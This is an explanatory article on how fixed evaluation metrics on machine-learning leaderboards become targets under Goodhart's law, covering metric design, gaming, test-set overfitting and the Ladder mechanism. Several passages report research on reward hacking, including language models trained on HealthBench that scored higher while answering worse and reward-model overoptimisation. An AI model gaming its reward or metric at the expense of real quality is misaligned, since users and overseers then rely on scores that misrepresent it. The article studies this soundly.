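# Fixed evaluation metrics on machine-learning leaderboards: how they become targets and how they are replaced

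## What a leaderboard holds fixed, and why

In machine learning, a leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores on a benchmark. A benchmark consists of a task, test data, a scoring rule called the metric, and set conditions for running the systems. Funders and researchers have compared systems this way since the late 1980s, and a leading score can now help to get a paper accepted or impress shareholders. Organisers usually choose the metric when they publish the benchmark and keep it, often for years, so that old and new results stay comparable. This also gives developers time to tune their systems to the metric. Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure becomes less useful as a measure once people stand to gain from raising it. If it holds here, a high score means less the longer the metric stays in use. Organisers can change the metric to reduce this risk, but new results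 are then no longer comparable with earlier ones.

### The parts of a leaderboard

MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, makes a simple first case. A system looks at each image and names the digit, and the metric is accuracy, the share it gets right. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use MNIST to illustrate the four components they find in a benchmark of this kind: a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and test portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The score is an average over the test items:

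$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a test item, $f(x_i)$ is the system's output, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ is the metric applied to one item. For accuracy, $\ell$ is 1 if output and answer match and 0 otherwise. (Some metrics take the whole set of outputs at once instead of averaging over items, but they do the same job.)

With MNIST there is little else to decide, since the model takes in an image and outputs a digit. Testing a language model also involves deciding how to word the prompt, whether to include worked examples, which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and how much computing it may use. These conditions make up the protocol, and changing them can affect a score as much as improving the model would. For some years, every developer quoted a score on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice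 questions on academic subjects. According to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% when it could reason at length and choose among several attempts, and 83.7% with the usual prompt of five worked examples. Google compared the higher figure with a score that OpenAI's GPT-4 got with the usual prompt, which was unfair even though the data and metric were the same for both models.

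Most current leaderboards cover several benchmarks, so they also need a rule for combining scores into one rank. The firm Artificial Analysis publishes a widely quoted index that does this. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 draws on nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science, general). The metrics differ a lot between benchmarks. On one set of office-automation tasks, for example, a system's score for each task is the share of objectives it completed, or zero if it broke a guardrail. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights and has changed them between versions. The list that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June for version 4.1 had ten components with weights from 4% to 20%.

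Weighting tasks equally is also a choice. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran for openly available models, the user DaytonaPhil objected in *Average Column* that the column of averages was statistically invalid. The organisers kept the column, saying they wanted each task to count as one block, however many questions it had. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the top contenders. For example, if a benchmark averages ranks, a weak newcomer that places between the two leaders on one task and below both on all the others widens the gap between them on that task only, which can reverse their overall order.

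### The same outputs under two metrics

Suppose three systems face the same 100 questions and may decline to answer. The figures are invented.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 (1st) | 20 (3rd) |
| B | 55 | 25 | 20 | 55 (2nd) | 30 (2nd) |
| C | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 (3rd) | 40 (1st) |

The last two columns score the same answers, but the ranking reverses because the final column subtracts a point for each wrong answer. More generally, if each wrong answer loses $k$ points, a system with $c$ right and $i$ wrong answers scores $c - k\,i$. With these figures, all three systems tie at $k = 1/3$. A leads when $k$ is smaller, and C leads when it is larger.

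The value of $k$ also determines when guessing improves a system's expected score. A system that is right with probability $q$ gains on average from answering only if $q > k/(1+k)$. With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough. With $k = 1/3$, the chance must be better than one in four, which is what blind guessing gives on a four-option question, and with $k = 1$ it must be better than one in two. Choosing $k$ therefore means deciding how much harm a wrong answer does, and more test data will not settle that.

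Something close to this happened with real models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions to 36 language models and told them that declining was better than answering wrongly. Their main metric is the last column of the table, scaled to run from −100 to 100:

$$\text{OI} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

where $p$ counts partly correct answers and $a$ counts abstentions. On plain accuracy, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 led with 39%. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right, which is about 49% of all questions, so its index comes out near −10. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% right, was wrong much less often, and took first place with 4.8. Only three models scored above zero.

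The new metric also has a flaw, which Jackson and colleagues point out. A model that declined all 6,000 questions would score 0 and come fourth. The formula allows this, though every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

### Why organisers keep the metric

The simplest argument for keeping a metric is that changing it breaks comparison with earlier scores. VentureBeat reported that when Artificial Analysis moved its index to version 4.0, top models went from 73 on the old scale to 50 or below on the new one. The models had not got worse, but readers could no longer measure a year's progress in the field by subtracting one published score from the other.

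*Devising ML Metrics*, a Center for AI Safety guide by MMLU co-creator Dan Hendrycks with Thomas Woodside, makes about the strongest case for stability. It argues that a benchmark should be comparable across time and so should be designed never to need updating. The benchmark should use the metric its field already uses, because researchers ignore unfamiliar ones, and report a single number if at all possible. Hendrycks also opposes using human judges for scoring, partly because they are expensive and academics need approval from an ethics board to use them. With an automatic metric, developers can test one idea after another without recruiting judges or seeking approval.

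Holding the test fixed also helps settle disputes, and the best evidence for this is historical. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces benchmarking in AI to speech recognition, a field so discredited by the 1970s that American funders had mostly given up on it. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, proposed a contest in which systems would transcribe unseen recordings and be scored on the words they got right. The first contest, in 1987, compared a system from Carnegie Mellon University that relied on hand-written rules with one from the company BBN that used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly. That might have been luck, so DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical system beat the rule-based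 one decisively.

Everyone involved knew that the metric was crude. It did not account for how common a word was, what it meant or whether it mattered to the sentence. It still settled a question that years of argument had not, because both camps had agreed to it beforehand. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), makes a similar claim about ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and that it took striking results on a benchmark the community understood to change minds.

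According to Hardt, a leaderboard's ranking can be trusted further than its scores. Accuracies shift when researchers move to a new dataset, even a similar one, but the order of the models mostly stays the same. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images made to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, the models finished in the same order as on ImageNet. This is good evidence for benchmarks, but it doesn't show that rankings stay the same when the metric changes. In the Omniscience results, changing the metric changed which model came first.

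### What a fixed metric leaves out

Koch and Peterson present the speech-recognition story as a success, but they are also among the critics. In the early years of machine learning, papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a reader could see which method learned most from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots. Koch and Peterson argue that if a contribution counts only when it beats the best existing score, the safe career move is to slightly improve the current best system. They connect this with the years after 2013, when neural networks boomed and research on other families of methods stalled. They attribute this only partly to benchmarks, since cheap graphics processors and money from large technology firms also contributed.

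In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) use the term "exaptation tax" for the harm that fixed benchmarks do to new approaches. In biology, an exaptation is a trait that evolved for one use and later proves decisive for another, such as the jaw bones that became part of the mammalian ear. Ideas can also prove decisive later, if someone keeps working on them while they look uncompetitive. But a new approach to a benchmarked problem has to match rivals that have had years of tuning. Neural machine translation existed in some form by 1997, but statistical systems dominated the field until computing power and training methods caught up.

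*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI systems remain poor at learning continually over long periods partly because no strong benchmark measures this ability.

Lotfi and colleagues address the objection that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost, and that every example they cite eventually succeeded. They concede this and draw an analogy with conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to matter. The analogy is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how large the loss is. They also say explicitly that benchmarking was not a mistake, and propose keeping it while making room for work it cannot rank. Hardt starts from the other side, but the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. He lists the standard complaints about benchmarks, writes "All of this is true", and then asks why benchmarks worked anyway.

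Much of the critics' case is against ranking on any single number, fixed or not. Replacing accuracy with a better metric would do little for an idea that scores badly on both. Their narrower objection to *fixed* metrics is that a quality the metric misses goes unrewarded for as long as the metric stays, and developers have no reason to report it.

### Checking a metric against the quality it stands for

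A metric stands in for something that people care about but cannot measure directly, such as the quality of a translation or the reliability of a model's knowledge. Freiesleben and Zezulka separate two inferences that readers of leaderboards tend to treat as one. The first is that the score is a good estimate of how the system would score on more items of the same kind, which holds if the test items are a large enough random sample and the systems have not trained on them. The second is that the system is good at a task such as classifying images, which requires further assumptions that need their own evidence. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to an even broader inference, in which researchers treat a handful of influential benchmarks as measures of progress towards general intelligence.

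Meta-evaluation tests the metric itself. Researchers usually collect outputs from many systems, have people rate them carefully, score the same outputs with the metric, and see how well the two agree. Machine translation researchers have done this most systematically, through WMT, an annual conference with shared tasks. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested metrics on 16 language pairs with around 20 translation systems each. For most pairs, human raters marked the errors in a translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. Agreement was measured at the system level, by whether the metric ranked whole systems in the same order as the raters, and at the segment level, by whether it picked the better of two translations of the same passage. Large language models acting as judges came top at the system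 level, while three older and simpler metrics took the top places at the segment level, a result that Lavie and colleagues call surprising and cannot fully explain. A leaderboard needs system-level agreement, but a developer looking for bad translations needs segment-level agreement and might want a different metric.

Human ratings are an imperfect standard because raters disagree with one another. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026) found that translation metrics seemed to hold up well on unfamiliar subject matter, but most of this apparent robustness disappeared when the analysis accounted for rater disagreement. It recommends comparing a metric's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another.

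Metric stagnation occurs when a field keeps using a metric after meta-evaluation has shown that it misleads or that a better one exists. Saturation occurs when the best systems score so near the ceiling that their scores no longer separate them. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), this can happen within months of a benchmark's release. Leakage occurs when test items turn up in the training material, so that a system can score well from memory whichever metric is used.

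In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) examined results on 2,298 benchmark datasets in the public repository Papers with Code. They found only one metric for 77.2% of the datasets. Accuracy was the most common metric, used for 38% of datasets, and it usually appeared alone. Its main weakness is that it can be high on an unbalanced test set even when a system has learned nothing. For example, if 95% of the test items belong to one class, a system that always names that class is 95% accurate. Statisticians had proposed several metrics that avoid this problem, but few papers used them. Accuracy does not have this problem on balanced test sets, so these figures do not show how many rankings a better metric would have changed.

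## How competition turns a metric into a target

A flawed metric does limited harm until people build systems to suit it, and leaderboards give them a reason to. Goodhart's law began as an economist's remark about monetary policy.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had been most steadily related to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart discussed this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, in *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted in 1984). He proposed as "Goodhart's Law" that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure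 on it to control something. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version usually quoted today, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audits of British universities. She was restating a formulation by Keith Hoskin. The American psychologist Donald Campbell had already proposed a related law, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, say that he arguably came first. According to Campbell, the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

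These are three different claims. Goodhart's concerns a statistical relationship, which can break down without anyone cheating. Strathern's is all-or-nothing and covers any measure. Campbell's is a matter of degree, and it adds that the activity itself gets worse. This happened in a school programme in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught them the answers to items on the final test, spoiling both the test and the teaching. For leaderboards, the equivalent of the damaged teaching would be research that pursues small, safe gains in score, which Koch and Peterson complain about.

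Goodhart also noticed that the authority that sets a target wants to report success, and may tolerate manipulation for that reason. Leaderboard organisers could be in the same position if the leaderboard's reputation depends on visible progress.

### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to leaderboards, the argument runs as follows.

1. The metric is an imperfect stand-in for quality.
2. Developers gain from a higher score.
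3. Some ways of raising the score leave quality where it was, and they cost less than improving quality.
4. So, over time, a high score says less about quality.

Hardly anyone disputes that metrics are imperfect. Meta-evaluation can measure how imperfect a given metric is for a given set of systems.

Models that rank higher on leaderboards tend to be used more, but this is weak evidence that developers gain from the score itself. Good models would both rank high and attract users even if no user ever looked at a leaderboard. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a correlation between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) compared ratings from LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Models within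 150 rating points of the leader accounted for 70% of the text processed.

The behaviour of developers is better evidence that leaderboard scores matter to them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena) had an undisclosed policy that let a few favoured companies test many variants of a model in private and release only the best.

The argument depends most on the claim that a score can be raised easily without improving what it is meant to measure, and this is also the easiest claim to doubt. One recent experiment at least shows that such gains exist. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes language models trained to raise their score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with its own list of criteria for each example. Under one way of combining the criteria into a reward, the score rose, but the models fell below their untrained starting point on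 a separate set of criteria written by practising clinicians and not used in training. One thing these criteria cover is whether a response states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. A language model did the marking in both cases, so the decline was on a second metric, though one closer to what a patient needs.

Unlike that experiment, *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) estimated costs, using a family of small language models that differ in how much training of each kind they received. For about half of the test questions, the cheapest way to raise the score was supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on example answers. Reinforcement learning was cheapest for a third, and more of the initial training on general text was cheapest for 14%. A plain average over questions therefore steers developers towards whatever fine-tuning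 can fix. These results show that some points are much cheaper to gain than others, but they don't establish that the cheap gains fail to reflect real improvement.

The step to the conclusion is also a prediction, and it fails if developers run out of tricks early or if they gain more from real quality elsewhere than from tricks on the leaderboard.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a score can diverge from quality, expanding on Garrabrant's earlier essay *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The four often occur together.

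Regressional Goodhart requires no cheating, and no change in anyone's behaviour. Write a system's score as

$$M = V + E$$

where $V$ is its quality and $E$ is the metric's error, both measured from the average system and independent of each other. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of a system with score $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\; m$$

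If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a system that scores 3 units above average has an expected quality 1.5 units above average. The other 1.5 units are error in its favor. The system at the top of a leaderboard is therefore probably both good and lucky. The fraction equals the square of the correlation between score and quality, so equal variances correspond to a correlation of about 0.71. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected lead in quality would be 81% of the lead in score.

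Picking the top scorer still makes sense, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out. If quality and error have equal variances, a system that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5 and one that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, so only the size of the lead is inflated. A second metric with independent errors would give a fair estimate of the winner's quality.

The same model applies to the private testing on Chatbot Arena. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies it to picking the best-scoring of $N$ candidates. On average, the best of ten scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. How much of that lead reflects quality rather than error depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. Variants of one model probably differ very little. If the variance of their quality is a ninth of the variance of the error, only a tenth of the winner's lead reflects quality.

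Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that held for ordinary scores breaks down at extreme ones. Suppose 3% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong. Among systems that score between 40% and 80%, a higher score nearly always means a better system. But a perfect system would score 97%, so a system can score higher only by reproducing mistakes in the key, perhaps because they were in its training data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change comes suddenly.

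In causal Goodhart, score and quality are correlated, but the developer's changes raise the score without improving quality. For example, models that know more do better on multiple-choice tests, but drilling a model on the multiple-choice format can raise its score without teaching it anything about the subject. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the effect appears when someone changes a system to raise its score, but not when someone only chooses among existing systems by score. A leaderboard that ranked finished systems once, without advance notice, would therefore avoid it.

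Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Companies that submit only their luckiest variant are one example, and a company that pressed for test items that suit its model would be another. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models the second case and finds that the incentive grows with the stakes attached to the scores and with how easily outsiders can influence the benchmark's design. Manheim and Garrabrant include Campbell's law in this category, along with the "cobra effect", named after a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

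*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use, and that regressional error doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters for leaderboards because regressional error explains why a winner's score overstates its quality, but not why scores would become less informative as a benchmark ages. As long as the spreads of quality and error don't change, the effect is as large on a benchmark's first day as it is five years later.

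### One unit of quality or three points of score

Suppose a developer can spend a month either improving a system's real quality by one unit, which also adds one point to its score, or using a trick that adds three points and no quality. Two developers start with systems of equal quality and equal scores. The first improves her system and the second uses the trick. The leaderboard now shows the second system two points ahead, although it is the worse of the two. A reader who applied the regression formula to its three-point gain would estimate that its quality rose by 1.5 units, when it did not rise at all. The estimate is wrong because the formula assumes that error is random, and the second developer introduced this error deliberately.

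A developer who cares only about the score will always use the trick. Most also care about quality, because customers notice it to some extent. Suppose each unit of quality is worth an extra $\lambda$ points to the developer, on top of the point it adds to the score. Real work then earns $1+\lambda$ and the trick earns 3, so the developer does the real work if $\lambda > 2$. The danger is greatest where buyers have little information besides the leaderboard, because $\lambda$ is smallest there.

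Haupt and colleagues work out a general version of this choice. In their model a lab can put effort into several activities, each of which raises the scores on some test items. Its best choice is

$$a^{*} = C^{-1}A^{\top}v$$

where $A$ gives the effect of each activity on each item, $C$ describes the costs, and $v$ contains the weights that the benchmark's designer has put on the items. The value of each item to society does not appear. It can enter only through the weights, so Haupt and colleagues ask which weights a designer should choose. For a single item the answer is

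$$v^{*} = \frac{x\,w}{x + r\,s}$$

Here $w$ is the item's value to society, $x$ is how readily labs can improve on it, $s$ is the variance of the noise in the results, and $r$ is the lab's aversion to risk. If $rs$ equals $x$, the item should count for half its value. The noise matters because it discourages a risk-averse lab from investing.

Reweighting is useful if the tricks work only on certain items and the designer knows which ones. It can't do much about a trick that works equally well on every item.

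Stricter pass marks also have limits. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models people who move up and down a series of levels based on tests, and who can either improve or game the test. If gaming takes little enough effort, no set of thresholds gets them to improve at all. Under the settings of one simulation, this happens when gaming takes less than 28% as much effort as honest improvement. In the example above, gaining a point by the trick takes a third as much effort as gaining one honestly, but the two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison.

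### When pursuing a proxy helps and when it harms

Researchers have used mathematics to study how quality changes as people push a score higher and higher. The change depends mostly on how the errors are distributed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, begin with normally distributed quality and error, and allow the two to be related. Among systems that score above some high cutoff $m$, expected quality is approximately

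$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m$$

where $a$ is the variance of quality, $b$ the variance of error and $c$ their covariance. With $c = 0$ and $a = b$, this is the one half from before. (Their proof assumes that quality varies more than error, so the equal case is the boundary.) Quality keeps rising with the cutoff, so selecting on the score keeps paying off. But among the systems above the cutoff, the correlation between score and quality shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to $1/m$. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart. On a leaderboard it would mean that the top ten are good systems in a fairly arbitrary order.

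The problem is worse when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, most quirks of a metric might add a point or two to a score, while an occasional bug in the scoring script adds forty. The highest scores would then come mainly from exploiting such bugs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than that of quality, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly reports that further optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the tail of the errors gets heavier relative to that of quality.

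Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where quality is lowest. Expected quality then falls towards zero as the cutoff rises, and in one version doubling the cutoff cuts expected quality to a quarter of its value. The fall is faster when the errors have a lighter tail, the reverse of what earlier work with independent errors suggested.

Most of these results concern scores that can rise without limit, whereas a percentage score cannot exceed 100. They are more useful for identifying which errors are dangerous than for predicting what will happen on a particular leaderboard. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

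*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a related result for AI agents that pursue an imperfectly specified reward. Under what the paper calls "Goldilocks' law", however little information the reward carries about the true goal, some such reward will improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the reward will cause a catastrophe unless the reward carries an astronomical amount of information about that goal. Developers competing on a leaderboard are a much less extreme case, but a metric may similarly guide progress until they become good at optimising it, and then mislead them.

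Gao and colleagues found experimental evidence of such a decline. When they optimised language models against a learned model of human preferences, further optimisation beyond some point made true quality worse. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that "true" quality in that study was itself the output of a fixed model that stood in for human judges. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate the preference model deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

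### Why time matters

Developers tend to make the easiest improvements in quality first. In the earlier example, suppose a month's work now yields only half a unit of quality. Real work then earns $(1+\lambda)/2$ against 3 for the trick, and the developer needs $\lambda > 5$ instead of $\lambda > 2$ to prefer real work. Tricks also run out. Once a system formats its answers exactly as the scoring script expects, formatting can't raise its score further. Whether a metric decays depends on whether real improvements or tricks run out faster, which could easily differ between benchmarks.

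Developers also need time to learn what raises the score. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated this with six model developers, 51 groups of users and 13 benchmarks over 40 rounds. The simulated developers don't know exactly how much weight each benchmark gives to abilities such as coding or safety, but they revise their guesses each round by comparing their expected and actual scores. A gap opens between scores and user satisfaction if the benchmarks weight the abilities differently than users do and if developers discover that work aimed at the benchmark raises scores faster than work aimed at users. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that they partly built this gap into the model, so the simulation shows that the explanation is coherent but not whether it is true of real developers. A less obvious result was that keeping the test items and weights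 private narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

As a field matures, the gaps between its systems also shrink. On LM Arena, Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model narrowed by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. This can make a score less informative even if no one uses a trick. Suppose differences in quality halve while the metric's errors stay the same size. The variance of quality falls to a quarter, and the fraction in the regression formula drops from 1/2 to 1/5. A system 3 units above average in score would then have an expected quality only 0.6 units above average. A trick that raises a score by a given amount also moves a system past more rivals when the gaps are small.

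Raman and colleagues also report more reassuring findings. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind, but several kept distinctive strengths and weaknesses throughout. Use on OpenRouter also spread across more developers, which one wouldn't expect if every customer bought whatever ranked first. Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused any of these patterns.

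A metric's validation also becomes outdated as systems improve. Researchers can check a new metric against human judgments only on the systems that exist at the time. If those systems are weak, the check shows only that the metric can tell bad outputs from mediocre ones, but people may later use it to tell good outputs from excellent ones, as they did with BLEU, a word-overlap metric for machine translation. This is another case of extremal Goodhart, and it can happen even if every developer is honest.

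Finally, tricks for raising scores spread among developers. While only some developers use a trick that adds three points, their systems can outrank better ones that lead by less than that without it. Once every developer has adopted it, all the new scores are three points too high and the order is right again. Rankings often stay accurate even when test data is heavily reused, which would be consistent with scores being inflated evenly. But a new system that is no better than one from five years ago now scores three points more, so the leaderboard shows progress that didn't happen. Organisers keep a metric fixed largely so that people can compare new systems with old ones.

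## Overused test data and exploited metrics are different faults

People use "Goodhart's law" for two different ways a score can rise without any gain in quality. The first is test-set overfitting. If a developer tries hundreds of settings on the same 1,000 questions and keeps whichever scores best, part of the gain is luck with those questions and disappears on new ones. The second is metric exploitation. If the metric favours long answers, a developer can raise the score by training the system to write at length. Replacing the questions doesn't remove this gain, because the metric still favours length.

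### Telling the two apart

To diagnose the fault, evaluators can run old and new systems on new items of the same kind, score the outputs with the old metric, and then score the same outputs with a better one. In this invented example, D is an older system and the other three are newer.

| System | Original items, old metric | New items, old metric | New items, better metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70 | 70 | 60 |
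| E | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| F | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| G | 80 | 80 | 70 |

The three newer systems, E, F and G, each lead D by ten points on the original test. E loses its lead on the new items, so it had overfitted. F keeps its lead on the new items but loses it under the better metric, so it had exploited the old one. G keeps its lead on the new items and under the better metric, so only G has improved.

D is a control, because new items are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones. If every system drops by five points, the new items are probably harder. The second step also depends on the supposedly better metric being better, which requires meta-evaluation to establish.

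In an evaluation of search systems, *MS MARCO* (2021) came close to running both steps. It had every participant run some private queries that did not count towards the public leaderboard, and scored 45 of them with both the benchmark's usual sparse relevance labels and much fuller ones from TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations. With the usual labels, the system that led the public leaderboard came fourth on average on the private queries under one metric and third under another. That could easily be chance, since only 45 private queries were scored this way, compared with 5,793 on the public leaderboard. The fuller labels had a different problem, because some teams may have trained on similar labels from an earlier year.

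### How repeated submission inflates the top score

Overfitting doesn't require anyone to cheat. Suppose 100 systems all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each takes the same test of 1,000 items. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

or about 1.3 points. As with the private variants on Chatbot Arena, the best of 100 lies about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the top system should show about 83%. On fresh items it would be expected to score 80% again.

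A larger test helps more than fewer submissions do. With 10,000 items, the best of 100 systems would score about 81%, whereas ten times as many systems on the original 1,000 items would raise the top score only to about 84%. These figures assume that systems make mistakes independently, but real systems tend to fail on the same items, which makes the inflation smaller.

The bias can be much larger if developers use each score to design the next submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that get at least half right, and then answers each question as most of the kept sets did. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the bias grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions against 4,000 hidden labels would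 produce a final entry that scores about 61%, although its true accuracy is 50%. Picking the best-scoring of the 1,000 would give about 53%.

### The Ladder mechanism

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, splits the hidden test data in two to protect its results. One part determines the public leaderboard during the contest, and the other determines the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth in the final ranking.

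The split protects the final ranking, but the public leaderboard can still mislead people while the contest runs. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to fix this. For each team, it works as follows.

1. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$ in advance, say one percentage point.
2. When a submission arrives, the organiser computes its score on the hidden labels but doesn't show it yet.
3. If the score beats the team's best displayed score by more than $\eta$, the leaderboard displays the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
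4. Otherwise the leaderboard displays the old best score again.

For example, a team with a displayed score of 80% submits a system that scores 80.7%. The leaderboard still shows 80%, and the team learns only that it has not gained more than a point. If its next system scores 81.4%, the leaderboard shows 81%.

This works because it limits how much a team can learn about the hidden labels. With a one-point step, the displayed score can rise at most about 100 times, and each time it can take only about 100 values. However many systems a team submits, there are relatively few sequences of feedback it could receive, and so relatively few systems it could have tailored to that feedback. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step size, the error in the displayed best score is at most of the order of

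$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

with high probability. The number of submissions enters only through its logarithm, whereas under Kaggle's method the error can grow with its square root. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. The price is that a team gets no estimate for a submission that fails to beat its best.

Choosing the step size before a contest is hard, so Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder without one. In this version, a new submission must beat the previous best by more than the standard error of the difference between them, computed item by item. They replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality and got nearly the same top ten as Kaggle did. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary contest, but not that it helps, because that contest had little overfitting. *Reducing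 overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test sample is small.

The Ladder also does not protect against metric exploitation. A team that discovers that the metric favours long answers and lengthens its own will make a large, statistically significant gain, which the leaderboard will display immediately.

### The ImageNet and Kaggle replications

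Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers may follow something like the Ladder without knowing it. If researchers use the test set only to check whether their latest system clearly beats the previous best, they learn little about individual test items. Two studies from 2019 tested whether years of reuse had spoiled popular test sets.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. For ImageNet, they took photographs with similar upload dates from the same website, Flickr, and gave workers on the same crowdsourcing platform nearly the same instructions. They tested about a decade's worth of published models on 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images, using accuracy as the metric throughout.

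Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. This looks like overfitting, but Recht and colleagues argue that it mostly isn't. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning on the old test sets, so overfitting should have cost them more. In fact they tended to lose less. The fitted lines, in percentage points, were

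$$\text{new} = 1.69 \cdot \text{old} - 72.7 \quad \text{(CIFAR-10)}$$

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \cdot \text{old} - 20.2 \quad \text{(ImageNet)}$$

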